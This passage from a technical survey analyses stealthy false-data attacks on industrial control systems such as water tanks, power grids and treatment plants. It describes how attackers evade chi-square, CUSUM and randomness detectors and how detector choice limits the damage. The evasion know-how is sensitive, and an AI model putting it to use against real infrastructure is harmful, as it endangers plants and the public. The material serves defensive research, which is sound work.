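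If the second pump instead splits its water 51 to 49, the cancellation is no longer exact, and the generic result applies. But the attack still moves each gauge by only a hundredth of the change in either pump's flow, which ordinary noise could easily hide. A generic result rules out perfect cancellation but sets no minimum for how visible an attack must be.

The parameters of a real plant also depend on one another. In a power grid, for example, a line's electrical properties affect the equations at both ends. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that their result still holds under such constraints, including those of power grids. But the graph test assumes a known starting state. If the operator doesn't know it, they must also check the plant's invariant zeros, which depend on the numerical values.

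### The security index

Researchers first defined the *security index* for meters in power grids and later adapted it to actuators. A meter's index is the smallest number of meters, including that one, that an attacker must falsify to change its reading without triggering a static monitor's alarm.

For meter $k$ in the linear grid model, Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks*, write the index as

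$$\alpha_k = \min_{\Delta\theta}\; \lVert H\,\Delta\theta \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (H\,\Delta\theta)_k = 1.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is a false change in the voltage angles, and $H\Delta\theta$ is the resulting change in the readings. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries, one for each meter the attacker has to falsify. The constraint ensures that meter $k$ is one of these meters.

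Their example is a small network with five readings and three unknown angles, here called $a$, $b$ and $c$. The table below lists the indices they report. The last column follows from the doubling argument and assumes that the attacker falsifies only one reading.

| Reading | Depends on | Security index | If only this reading is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-a-b$ | 2 | detectable, but not locatable |
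| 2 | $-a$ | 3 | locatable |
| 3 | $a$ | 3 | locatable |
| 4 | $a-c$ | 1 | undetectable |
| 5 | $-b$ | 2 | detectable, but not locatable |

Only reading 4 depends on $c$, so any value of reading 4 is consistent with the other readings. A false change in $b$ affects only readings 1 and 5, so an attacker who falsifies both can avoid detection. If only one of them is false, the operator can't tell which. A false change in $a$ affects readings 2 and 3 and at least one other.

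Hendrickx and colleagues compare these values with grid engineers' standard redundancy analysis. That analysis classifies reading 4 as critical, because no other reading can replace it, and the other four as redundant. It gives no obvious sign that readings 1 and 5 are easier to attack than 2 and 3.

Computing the index is NP-hard in general, but Hendrickx and colleagues found an efficient exact method for grids that measure the flow on every line and the power entering or leaving every bus. On these grids, the attacker can do no better than to shift the angles of a group of buses by the same amount. The flows within the group stay the same, so only the meters along its boundary change. Computing the index then means finding the boundary with the fewest meters, which is a version of the minimum-cut problem from graph theory and has fast algorithms.

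An actuator's index can change abruptly when the plant changes, and it is NP-hard to compute. Milošević and colleagues therefore propose a *robust* index that depends only on the wiring and again reduces to a minimum cut. It gives the number of components that would let an attacker stay hidden whatever the plant's numerical values. A low robust index is a clear warning, but a high one guarantees little, because the attacker may need fewer components under the actual values. *Actuator Security Index for Structured Systems* (2020) notes that the robust index finds only the actuators that are vulnerable for every set of values. The paper instead gives graph conditions for computing a structural index.

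Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, compute the index from recorded commands and measurements, without a model of the plant. They prove that the result equals the exact index if the recording is noise-free and long enough, and the commands in it are varied enough. Their algorithm still requires a combinatorial search, trying sets of components one after another, starting with the smallest.

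### Estimators since 2025

Recent work on estimation tries to avoid the exhaustive search by exploiting special structure. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) splits the plant into parts that evolve independently and estimates the state of each by a vote among the sensors. If more sensors may be false than the $2q$ condition allows, several candidate states can remain for each part, and the operator has to consider every combination. Two candidates in each of ten parts give 1,024 possible states. The paper therefore also proposes a faster but overly cautious way to compute safe commands.

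Other estimators assume a limited attacker. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes estimators for attacks that add a constant error to some of the sensors. These estimators need only the newest measurement at each step, so they don't have to store and reprocess a long record.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that, under certain conditions, can recover the exact state even if more than half the sensors give false readings. The limit of one half still applies to a guarantee against every possible attack. If three of five gauges on a tank read 480, 510 and 530 while the other two agree on 500, the operator has good reason to believe the pair. The operator would lose that reason if an attacker made the three false readings agree.

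The condition also matters for systems that only need to stay within safe limits. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies it to a safety monitor for machine-learned control of mobile phone networks. As the attack grows, an estimate of the state may get worse gradually, but the monitor's safety guarantee fails abruptly.

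## Attacks that stay below the alarm threshold

An attack on a plant's zero dynamics needs a suitable plant and a good model of it. Attackers who have neither can still avoid detection if they change the residual by less than the detector has to tolerate. The single tank's alarm limit is 5.2 millimetres at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Noise alone produces a residual of 3 millimetres or more in about 13% of readings, so the detector has to accept a residual of 3 millimetres, whether or not someone has falsified the reading.

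### Stealth against one detector

Teixeira and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the size of the residual stays below the alarm threshold at every step after the attack begins. Whether an attack meets this definition depends partly on luck, because noise affects the residual too. In a linear system the two contributions simply add up:

$$r_k = r_k^{\text{normal}} + r_k^{\text{attack}}$$

Teixeira and colleagues split the threshold in the same way. On their four-tank rig, the threshold was 0.4, of which 0.15 covered the normal residual and 0.25 was a margin to keep false alarms rare. An attack that adds less than 0.25 to the residual sets off no alarm as long as the normal residual stays within 0.15.

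A zero-dynamics attack that starts on the hidden trajectory adds nothing to the detector's residual, so it needs no margin below the alarm threshold. An attack that adds 0.2 to the residual passes this detector but might set off one with a smaller margin.

### Silence, and the usual number of alarms

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, study *zero-alarm* attacks, which never trigger the detector. Noise alone would occasionally set off the alarm, so the attacker has to remove its effect. In the worst case they consider, the attacker reads and controls every sensor and knows the model and the filter, and can therefore compute the residual that the true readings would produce. The attacker then falsifies the readings to replace that residual with a chosen one no larger than the alarm threshold.

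A long period with no alarms is itself unusual. With a 1% false-alarm rate and one reading a second, a healthy plant triggers an average of six alarms in ten minutes, and the chance of none is about 0.2%.

A *hidden* attack avoids this giveaway by letting the detector alarm at its usual rate. Tunga and colleagues point out that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the operator adds another check. This is possible because an alarm shows only that the residual exceeded the limit, not by how much. On the single tank, a residual of 6 millimetres and a residual of 1 metre each cause one alarm, but the larger one makes the filter move its estimate by half a metre. An operator who only counts alarms could overlook the larger residual among the day's 864 false alarms, though its size would be obvious to anyone who looked at it.

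Attackers who can't read live data can't cancel the noise, but they can keep the alarm rate close to normal by working slowly. Suppose someone makes the tank's gauge drift by half a millimetre a second. The filter follows the drift with a short lag, so the residual averages 1 millimetre instead of zero, and the alarm rate rises from 1% to about 2%. After ten minutes the gauge is wrong by 300 millimetres and the detector has raised about twelve alarms instead of six. On a healthy plant, it raises twelve or more in roughly one ten-minute period out of fifty.

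### How far the plant can drift

To compare detectors, researchers need a measure of the harm that an unnoticed attacker can do. The simplest is the largest steady deviation, which is how far the attacker can push the filter's estimate, or the plant itself, and hold it there. Murguia and Ruths show that under a zero-alarm attack with a constant residual $r$, the filter's error follows

$$e_{k+1} = A e_k - L\,r + w_k.$$

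Normally the residual contains the filter's error, and the filter uses it to reduce that error. The attacker has replaced the residual with a number that carries no information about the error, so the filter can no longer reduce it. The error then evolves as the uncontrolled plant would, with a constant disturbance of size $Lr$ at each step.

The result depends on $A$. Suppose the attack adds a push of 1 millimetre per step. If the plant by itself loses a tenth of any deviation at each step ($A = 0.9$), the error levels off at 10 millimetres. If deviations persist ($A = 1$), the error grows by 1 millimetre per step for as long as the attack lasts. If they grow by a tenth at each step ($A = 1.1$), the error passes 1 metre within 50 steps. Murguia and Ruths can therefore give an upper bound on the harm only for plants that are stable without control.

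The single tank has $A = 1$, so the estimation error has no steady maximum. If the attacker holds the residual at the limit of 5.2 millimetres and the filter gain is one half, the estimate drifts from the true level by about 2.6 millimetres a second, or 155 millimetres a minute.

Even for a stable plant, the largest steady deviation can understate the danger. Suppose every deviation changes sign and shrinks by a tenth at each step ($A = -0.9$). A constant push of 1 millimetre produces a steady deviation of only about half a millimetre, because each push partly cancels the effect of the last. If the push also changes sign at each step, the deviation grows towards 10 millimetres. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* instead works out the *reachable set*, which contains all the states and estimation errors that an attacker could cause without being detected. It treats the attacker's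 task as a control problem with the constraint of not tripping the detector.

### Mo and Sinopoli's condition

In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) analysed when an attacker who controls only some of the sensors can destabilise a plant without triggering its failure detector. Their plant is linear with Gaussian noise. It has a Kalman filter and an LQG controller, which chooses commands that keep the average squared deviation and the control effort small.

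The attack can make the plant's real motion grow without limit if two conditions hold. First, the plant must have an unstable mode (the motion that belongs to an unstable pole) that registers only on sensors the attacker controls. Second, the false readings must be able to steer the filter's error into that mode. As in a pole-dynamics attack, the growth then goes undetected because the residual changes by no more than a small, fixed amount.

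For the balanced pendulum, the attacker would need to control the tilt sensor and every other sensor that reacts to the tilt. If even one trusted sensor registers the growing motion, its residual grows too and reveals the attack. Protecting a sensor that doesn't react to the tilt wouldn't help reveal it.

*Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) calls such plants *perfectly attackable* and notes that later work extended the result to larger classes of detectors. For an unstable plant, then, which sensors are protected can matter more than which test is used.

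### A slow bias on the four tanks

For a *bias injection* attack, a constant false offset introduced slowly, the attacker has to know only how the offset eventually affects the residual and the state. Teixeira and colleagues write these two effects as $G_r a$ and $G_x a$, where $a$ is the offset. The worst stealthy bias solves

$$\max_a \lVert G_x a \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert G_r a \rVert \le \delta,$$

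where $\delta$ is the detector's margin. The maximum is finite exactly when every offset that leaves no lasting trace in the residual also leaves the state unchanged. The single tank fails this condition, because a slipped gauge leaves no lasting trace in its residual. When the maximum is finite, it is proportional to $\delta$, so a detector with twice the margin permits twice the damage.

The transition has to be slow, because a sudden offset would produce a large residual before the filter adjusted. Fault-detection engineers already knew that gradual faults are hard to detect.

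Teixeira and colleagues tested a bias attack on their four-tank rig in the configuration without an unstable zero. The simulated attacker falsified the commands to one pump and the readings of one gauge, and the detector raised no alarm at any point in the run. The attack began at about 70 seconds, and one of the upper tanks overflowed at about 225 seconds. The attacker then withdrew the bias, and the water returned to its normal levels by about 350 seconds.

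The zero-dynamics attack emptied a tank in 25 seconds, while the bias attack took about 155 seconds to overflow one. But the bias attack needed neither an unstable zero nor an exact model of the plant, and the detector never caught it. As in the other run, the researchers chose the margin of 0.25 for illustration. In a separate run, they blocked 90% of the data packets from both gauges. The residual rose but again stayed below the threshold, and the water levels hardly changed, so an attack can go undetected without doing much harm.

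### Adding up small residuals

A detector that judges each residual by itself gives the attacker the same allowance at every step. The *CUSUM* detector, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 to find shifts in an average, keeps a running total instead:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b)$$

Here $z_k$ is the chi-square score of the latest residual. At each step, the detector adds $z_k$ to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance $b$, but never lets the total fall below zero. When the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

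Suppose an attack holds the single tank's residual at 3 millimetres, which the chi-square detector misses. The score is then 2.25 at every step. With $b = 1.25$, the total grows by 1 every second and crosses a threshold of 10 in the eleventh second.

Murguia and Ruths prove that the total stays bounded on average in a healthy plant if the allowance $b$ is larger than the average score, which equals the number of sensors. In their simulation with three sensors, an allowance 5% above this value kept the total under control, while one 5% below it let the total climb steadily without any attack. No exact formula gives the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, so they approximate the total by a finite number of levels and calculate the average time it takes to reach the top one. With the allowance 5% above the minimum, they aimed for a false-alarm rate of 2% and measured 1.96%, but when they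 aimed for 25% they measured about 20%.

An attacker who knows about the CUSUM detector can hold the score at exactly $b$, so that the total stops growing. On the single tank with $b = 1.25$, the largest residual the attacker can sustain falls from 5.2 to 2.2 millimetres, and the drift falls from 2.6 to 1.1 millimetres a second. The attacker can also start with one larger push that raises the total as far as the threshold allows, but in a stable plant the effect of that push dies out. To size the push without setting off an alarm, the attacker needs the current value of the total, which the detector does not send over the network. Murguia and Ruths count this as an advantage of CUSUM, but it is limited because an attacker who skips the push does not need this value.

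For a stable plant, the ratio between the steady deviations that the two detectors permit is

$$\frac{\text{chi-square}}{\text{CUSUM}} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{b}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chi-square detector's threshold. With two sensors and $b$ close to its minimum of 2, the ratio is 1.5 at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 2.1 at 1% and 2.6 at 0.1%. Murguia and Ruths write that the chi-square detector permits at least twice the deviation between 1% and 10%, but their own formula gives that only near the 1% end. They also state that the detectors would be equal at a false-alarm rate of 63%. In fact the score exceeds 2 in 37% of readings and stays below it in the other 63%, so the correct rate is 37%. Either rate would be useless in practice, so the conclusion that CUSUM permits less harm still holds.

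CUSUM's advantage depends on how $b$ is tuned. In a simulation of a chemical reactor, Murguia and Ruths set $b$ to twice its minimum, and at a false-alarm rate of 2% the chi-square detector permitted only 28% more deviation than CUSUM. With $b$ close to the minimum, it would have permitted about 80% more. But a smaller $b$ requires a higher threshold for the same false-alarm rate, and a higher threshold leaves more room for a single large push. At 2%, the threshold was 4.1 with the larger $b$ and 12.3 with $b$ just above the minimum.

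### Longer windows

A *windowed* chi-square detector adds up the scores of the last few readings and compares the sum with a threshold. Tunga and colleagues compared it with the other two on a simulated reactor with three sensors, with all three detectors tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the highest score an attacker could hold at every step and the resulting deviation relative to CUSUM, calculated from the square root of that score.

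| Detector | Threshold on the sum | Highest constant score | Permitted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, one reading | 7.81 | 7.81 | 1.61 |
| Window of 4 readings | 21.03 | 5.26 | 1.32 |
| Window of 50 readings | 179.58 | 3.59 | 1.09 |
| CUSUM with $b = 3$ | does not affect the steady score | 3 | 1 |

Longer windows help the detector because noise averages out. The sum of fifty scores varies less, relative to its average, than a single score does, so the detector can set its limit relatively closer to the sum's normal value. Tunga and colleagues prove that the permitted deviation approaches that of CUSUM as the window grows. They also found that constant attacks did the most lasting damage, but they left the proof to future work. An attacker could instead use a whole window's allowance on one reading, which does less damage over time but can do more at once.

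The damage depended even more on how the attacker divided the false signal among the sensors than on the detector. The worst division caused 163% more damage than shifting all three readings equally.

### Tests for randomness

A constant residual just below the alarm threshold does not look like noise. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) adds two standard statistical tests for each sensor. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the residuals in a window by magnitude, then compares the sum of the ranks of the positive residuals with the sum for the negative ones. The two sums should be similar if the residuals scatter evenly around zero. The runs test counts how often the sequence switches between rising and falling, and raises an alarm if there are too few or too many switches.

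An attacker who knows about both tests has to push some residuals to the limit on one side of zero and keep the rest just on the other side. The large residuals take the highest ranks, so there must be enough small ones for their ranks to add up to about half the total. The ranks from 1 to $n$ add up to roughly $n^2/2$, so in a long window about 71% of the residuals must be small, and the attacker can push only 29% to the limit. On the single tank, this would cut the drift from 2.6 to about 0.75 millimetres a second, which is less than an attacker could cause under CUSUM with $b = 1.25$. But the extra tests add false alarms of their own, and an unstable plant still diverges because the average residual isn't zero.

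In simulations of a small ground vehicle, with every test tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Wilcoxon test raised an alarm 99.8% of the time when an attack kept the residuals on one side. The runs test and CUSUM stayed near their normal alarm rates. When the attack instead followed a repeating pattern of rises and falls, the runs test raised an alarm every time and the other two did not detect it. A further attack passed both randomness tests, but CUSUM detected it. In experiments with a real vehicle, the randomness tests raised alarms for both kinds of false heading data, but the simple limit on the residual did not. Both attacks still led the vehicle into a taped-off area because nothing acted on the alarms.

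Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, propose a lighter test that stores no past readings. It checks whether each chi-square score is above or below the median, keeps running counts of the results, and raises an alarm when a count reaches a set limit. Without an attack, alarms occur at a predictable rate, 16.7% in one simulation, so too many or too few suggest an attack. Steady and alternating attacks pushed the rate outside the accepted range of about 10% to 23%, while CUSUM's alarm rate looked normal.

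The simulated attacks were designed to evade CUSUM but not the new test. The new test does not account for the size of a score, so an attacker could evade it by making the high scores higher while keeping the balance between high and low scores. Bonczek and Bezzo therefore use it together with CUSUM. Each added test removes some of the attacker's options, but the comparison is fair only if the attacker knows about the test.

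### Measuring a detector by the damage it permits

Computer security researchers usually judge a detector by its false-alarm rate and the share of attacks it catches. That share is zero by definition for every detector if the attacker always adapts to stay below the alarm threshold. Urbina and colleagues instead measure the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, and plot it against the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows a smaller deviation for the same expected time between false alarms.

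For the single tank with a chi-square detector, this trade looks as follows.

| False alarms per day | Alarm limit (mm) | Permitted drift (mm per second) |
|---|---|---|
| about 17,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 864 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 86 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

Cutting the false alarms from 864 a day to one increases the permitted drift by only 70%, because large residuals are rare under a bell curve. Halving the drift from the same starting point multiplies the false alarms by twenty. An operator can therefore limit the harm better by changing the detector or the model than by lowering the threshold. If the noise has more extreme values than a bell curve, keeping false alarms rare permits more drift than the table shows.

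On their water treatment testbed, Urbina and colleagues also made the acid pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped. A detector that used only the current residual missed this, but one that accumulated residuals caught it and every random attack they tried, a perfect score by the usual measure. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the test and the threshold, and had the attacker choose, at each step, the most damaging false reading that would not set off an alarm.

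The attacker aimed to bring the water's pH below 5, where the acid damages filters and pipes. This took less than 3 minutes when the detector used a linear model and more than 5 with the best nonlinear model. No model could prevent the damage given enough time. The better model gave the operator a few more minutes, which help only if someone responds to other signs in the meantime.

In another attack, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller closes the inlet at a reported 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1, so the reported level had to fall 0.3 metres behind the real one. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. Against the detector without memory, the attacks could spill large amounts of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent.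 A CUSUM detector prevented any spill while raising one false alarm every 170 minutes, a rate based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

The water level in this tank follows the same equation as in the single-tank example, so there is no steady maximum here either. CUSUM prevented the overflow because it slowed the drift and the attack ended on its own when the reported level reached 0.8 metres and the inlet closed. Deviation per unit of time is a sensible measure for such a plant because an operator can compare it with the time available.

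Each kind of test environment has its own weakness. Urbina and colleagues also recorded data from a working American water facility with more than 100 controllers. Such data give the most realistic false-alarm rates, but researchers can't attack a working facility to measure the damage. They can attack a testbed, as long as they don't break the equipment. Keeping the residual small by manipulating the pumps would have meant switching them on and off rapidly, which would have ruined them, so the researchers studied these attacks in simulation. Simulated attacks can do any amount of damage, but simulated noise is a poor guide to how often a real detector will raise false alarms.

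In all three settings, detectors that accumulated residuals allowed less harm than detectors without memory, which most earlier studies had used. Models that included the controller's commands did better than models that predicted each reading only from earlier ones, and models that used the relations between different signals did better still. Attacks through the actuators were harder to carry out undetected than attacks through the sensors, because noise keeps the attacker from predicting exactly how a false command will affect the next reading. The researchers were surprised that the control algorithm also mattered. A controller with integral action limited the damage from stealthy actuator attacks, much as it had slowed the sensor attack in Umsonst and Sandberg's laboratory.

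## Stealth against every possible test

Each detector in the last section missed some attacks, and each added test caught only some of those. A defender could keep adding tests without knowing how much a better one might catch. Information theory gives a limit on how well any possible test can detect an attack. The limit depends only on how much the statistics of the attacked measurements differ from those of normal ones.

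### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

Suppose the detector has a record of $k$ measurements and must decide whether an attack is in progress. Its false-alarm probability $p^F$ is the probability that it reports an attack when there is none, and its detection probability $p^D$ is the probability that it reports an attack when there is one. Both now refer to a single decision about the whole record, not to the share of time steps with an alarm.

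Neither number means much alone. A detector that always declares an attack has a detection probability of 1, but its false-alarm probability is also 1. A detector that ignores the data and declares an attack at random 30% of the time has a value of 0.3 for both. A detector is better than guessing only if $p^D$ exceeds $p^F$.

If the defender knew exactly how the attacked measurements were distributed, the best test would compare how likely the record is under attack with how likely it is under normal operation, and declare an attack if the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm probability is more likely to detect the attack. Real defenders can rarely run this test because they don't know what the attacker will do. An attack that escapes it also escapes every real detector, but a plant's own detector may miss attacks that this test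 would catch.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how well the ideal test can do. For normal measurements $y$ and attacked measurements $\tilde y$, with probability densities $f_y$ and $f_{\tilde y}$, it is

$$D(\tilde y \,\|\, y) = \int f_{\tilde y}(t)\, \log \frac{f_{\tilde y}(t)}{f_y(t)}\, dt.$$

This divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio during an attack, which measures how much evidence of the attack a record contains on average. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The divergences of independent readings add up.

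The Chernoff–Stein lemma converts the divergence into an error rate. Suppose the defender requires a test that misses at most a fixed share of attacks, say 5%. The lowest false-alarm probability any such test can achieve then shrinks roughly like $e^{-kD}$ as the number of readings $k$ grows, where $D$ is the divergence per reading.

The drifting gauge from the last section shows how much a better test can improve detection. A drift of half a millimetre a second shifts the average residual from 0 to 1 millimetre, against a normal spread of 2 millimetres. For a bell curve, the divergence is half the squared ratio of shift to spread, here 0.125 per reading. The chi-square detector barely responded to this drift, but a detector that averages the residuals over two minutes, with an alarm limit of 0.7 millimetres, would catch it 95% of the time, with a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 16,000.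 With five minutes of data and a limit of 0.81 millimetres, the false-alarm probability falls to about one in a trillion.

### Strict stealth and ε-stealth

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) used these ideas to define stealth without reference to any particular detector. The plant is linear with Gaussian noise, and a Kalman filter estimates its state. The attacker replaces the commands to the actuators and knows the plant's equations, the noise levels and the genuine commands, but can't foresee the noise.

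An attack is *strictly stealthy* if no detector ever achieves $p^D > p^F$, so the defender might as well guess. It is *ε-stealthy* if, for every detector that keeps its probability of missing the attack below some fixed level,

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\; -\frac{1}{k}\log p^F_k \le \epsilon.$$

In words, the false-alarm probability cannot fall exponentially at a rate higher than $\epsilon$ per time step. With a smaller $\epsilon$, the defender needs a longer record to reach the same confidence.

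Bai and colleagues prove that an attack is strictly stealthy if and only if the divergence between attacked and normal measurements is zero for records of every length. An $\epsilon$-stealthy attack must have a long-run divergence per step of at most $\epsilon$. An attack that meets this bound is $\epsilon$-stealthy if the attacked measurements are *ergodic*, meaning that averages over one long record converge to their expected values.

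### Two ways an attack betrays itself

In a healthy plant, the Kalman filter's residuals follow a bell curve with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and none of them helps to predict the next. An attack can disturb either property. Bai and colleagues show that the divergence splits into exactly these two parts:

$$\frac{D(\tilde y \,\|\, y)}{k} = \frac{I_1 + I_2 + \dots + I_k}{k} + \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_k}{k}.$$

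The left side is the divergence per step over a record of $k$ steps. The *mutual information* $I_n$ measures how much the earlier residuals reveal about the residual at step $n$ under attack. $D_n$ is the divergence between the distribution of that residual alone and the normal bell curve.

Suppose an attack keeps the mean and spread of the residuals normal but gives each residual a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one. A detector that ignores the order of the residuals would find nothing wrong, but the mutual information is about 0.14 per step, slightly more evidence than the drifting gauge provides. If an attack instead keeps the residuals independent but raises their variance by 50%, all the evidence comes from the second term and is about 0.05 per step.

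*Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) derives a related condition. It calls an attack asymptotically stealthy if no test can detect it in an infinitely long record. Checking every test is impossible, so the paper gives an equivalent condition for ergodic measurements, which compares how often each pattern of $L$ successive values occurs in the record with how often it would normally occur. Patterns of length one reveal whether the values have the wrong distribution, and longer patterns reveal whether they depend on earlier values.

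### How much harm a given level of stealth allows

An attack on the actuators that makes the filter's predictions worse also makes the residuals larger. Each residual is the error in the predicted output plus the sensor's own noise. The two are independent, and the attack doesn't change the noise, so any rise in the mean squared prediction error raises the mean squared residual by the same amount.

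The remaining question is how large the residuals can become for a given divergence. The least conspicuous way to enlarge them is to keep them independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and to multiply their covariance by some factor $d$. With $N$ outputs, this costs a divergence of $\tfrac{N}{2}(d - 1 - \log d)$ per step. Setting the cost equal to $\epsilon$ gives the largest possible $d$, and with it the bound that Bai and colleagues prove:

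$$\text{error under attack} \;\le\; \text{normal error} + N(d-1), \qquad d = \frac{2\epsilon}{N} + 1 + \log d.$$

The equation for $d$ has two solutions when $\epsilon$ is positive, and the bound uses the larger one. "Error" means the long-run average of the squared error in the predicted outputs, scaled by the normal covariance of the residuals. With one output and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $d$ is about 1.77, so the scaled error can rise by at most about 0.77.

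For the single tank, one unit of scaled error is 4 square millimetres, and the normal prediction error has a variance of 2. The table applies the bound to an attacker who controls the tank's inflow. The last column is only a rough guide because it uses the exponential law alone. A detector that has to catch nearly every attack needs longer than the column shows.

| ε per second | Largest rise in scaled error | Typical prediction error (1.4 mm without attack) | Time until the best test's false-alarm probability is about one in a million |
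|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 1.5 mm | 4 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.7 mm | 23 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 2.3 mm | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.0 mm | 14 seconds |

An attacker can hardly worsen the predictions if the attack must stay hidden from the best test for hours. For small $\epsilon$, the rise in prediction error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so an attack that causes half the rise takes about four times as long to detect. For large $\epsilon$, the bound on the rise grows in proportion to $\epsilon$.

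The bound is exact for *right-invertible* systems, in which some sequence of inputs can produce any desired sequence of outputs. The attacker needs to know both the model and the genuine commands to reach it, but gains nothing by also reading the sensors or even the full state. For other systems, Bai and colleagues could only construct an attack that comes near the bound, and a gap remained in their example with two inputs and three outputs.

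### Why strict stealth can be harmless

If $\epsilon = 0$, then $d = 1$ and the bound allows no rise. Bai and colleagues conclude that a strictly stealthy attacker cannot cause any degradation. Their theorem doesn't apply to the zero-dynamics attack, which emptied a tank while the gauges stayed steady, because it assumes a system without invariant zeros and the four-tank rig had one.

The theorem also measures harm by the error in the predicted output, which a zero-dynamics attack does not affect because it leaves the output unchanged. For example, two pumped upper tanks might drain at different speeds into one gauged lower tank. An attacker can again cancel one pump's effect with the other at any growth rate, so no single rate stands out as an invariant zero. The corollary applies and correctly implies that the operator can predict the gauge reading as well as before, even though one of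 the upper tanks overflows.

The corollary also fails for attacks on the sensors, because false readings break the link between the residual and the filter's real error. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, analyse a sensor that sends its residuals to a remote estimator, and an attacker who can read and change them. Genuine residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero, so they keep the same statistics if the attacker reverses their signs. No test on the received data can then detect the attack better than guessing, but the estimator makes every correction in the wrong direction.

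For a stable plant with one state variable, they find that this multiplies the mean squared estimation error by

$$1 + \frac{4A^2K^2\,\Sigma}{(1-A^2)\,P},$$

where $K$ is the filter's gain for updating its current estimate and $P$ is the normal error variance. With the single tank's noise levels but a plant that loses a tenth of any deviation at each step ($A = 0.9$), the error variance becomes about nine times as large. The closer $A$ is to 1, the greater the damage. Strict stealth is therefore harmless only under particular conditions, and which channel the attacker controls is one of them.

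Some engineers care about the state itself more than about how well the operator predicts a reading. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, work out the trade-off for a stable plant with one state variable, when an attacker adds a random signal to its input. To push the state away from its normal course by a given mean squared distance, the attacker must accept a divergence per step of at least

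$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \frac12\Big[\rho(\omega) - \log\big(1+\rho(\omega)\big)\Big]\, d\omega.$$

Here $\rho(\omega)$ is the ratio of the attack's power in the output to the output's normal power at frequency $\omega$. Any distortion makes this positive. The least detectable attack puts most of its power at frequencies where the output already fluctuates strongly. In a tank that drains slowly, these are usually the low frequencies. To find these frequencies, the attacker needs to know only how the system responds to inputs and how its output normally varies.

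This plant has no hidden state variables and no zero dynamics, so it also belongs to the favourable case. Together with the bound on prediction errors, the result means that for some plants, an attacker who controls the actuators cannot do any harm without leaving evidence.

### Evidence that keeps piling up

The definition of ε-stealth limits the evidence per time step but leaves the total unbounded. Khazraei and Pajic object that, for any positive $\epsilon$, the divergence may grow steadily until the defender has enough evidence to detect the attack. The drifting gauge would count as ε-stealthy with $\epsilon = 0.125$, although averaging its readings would expose it within minutes. A shift of only a tenth of the normal spread contributes 0.005 per step. With one reading a second, the defender could average an hour of readings and set an alarm limit halfway between the normal and shifted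 averages. This would catch the shift 99.9% of the time, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

The definition also counts short attacks as stealthy, even crude ones. The evidence from an attack that lasts 25 seconds averages to zero over an infinitely long record, so the attack is ε-stealthy for every positive $\epsilon$. The harm also averages to zero, so the bound remains consistent, but it is a poor guide for a plant that an attacker can wreck in half a minute.

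The definition that Khazraei and Pajic use instead applies at every moment. An attack is ε-stealthy in this stricter sense if no detector ever achieves

$$p^D_t - p^F_t > \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a detector with a 1% false-alarm probability would have at most an 11% chance of detecting the attack, however long the attack has been running.

A sufficient condition is that the total divergence $D$ since the attack began never exceeds $\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$. The proof uses the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which equals the largest difference between $p^D$ and $p^F$ that any test can achieve. This distance is at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.01 for the entire attack. The older definition, with the same $\epsilon$, allowed ten times that divergence in a single step. Strict stealth is the same under both definitions.

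### Nonlinear plants

An attack that meets the stricter definition can do lasting harm only if its traces fade while its effects grow. According to Khazraei and Pajic, this happens when an attacker falsifies all the sensors of a plant that is unstable without its controller. As in the pole-dynamics attack, the controller corrects an imaginary plant while the real one moves further and further from it. The imaginary plant starts only slightly off the normal course and soon returns to it, so the readings come to look just as they would without an attack.

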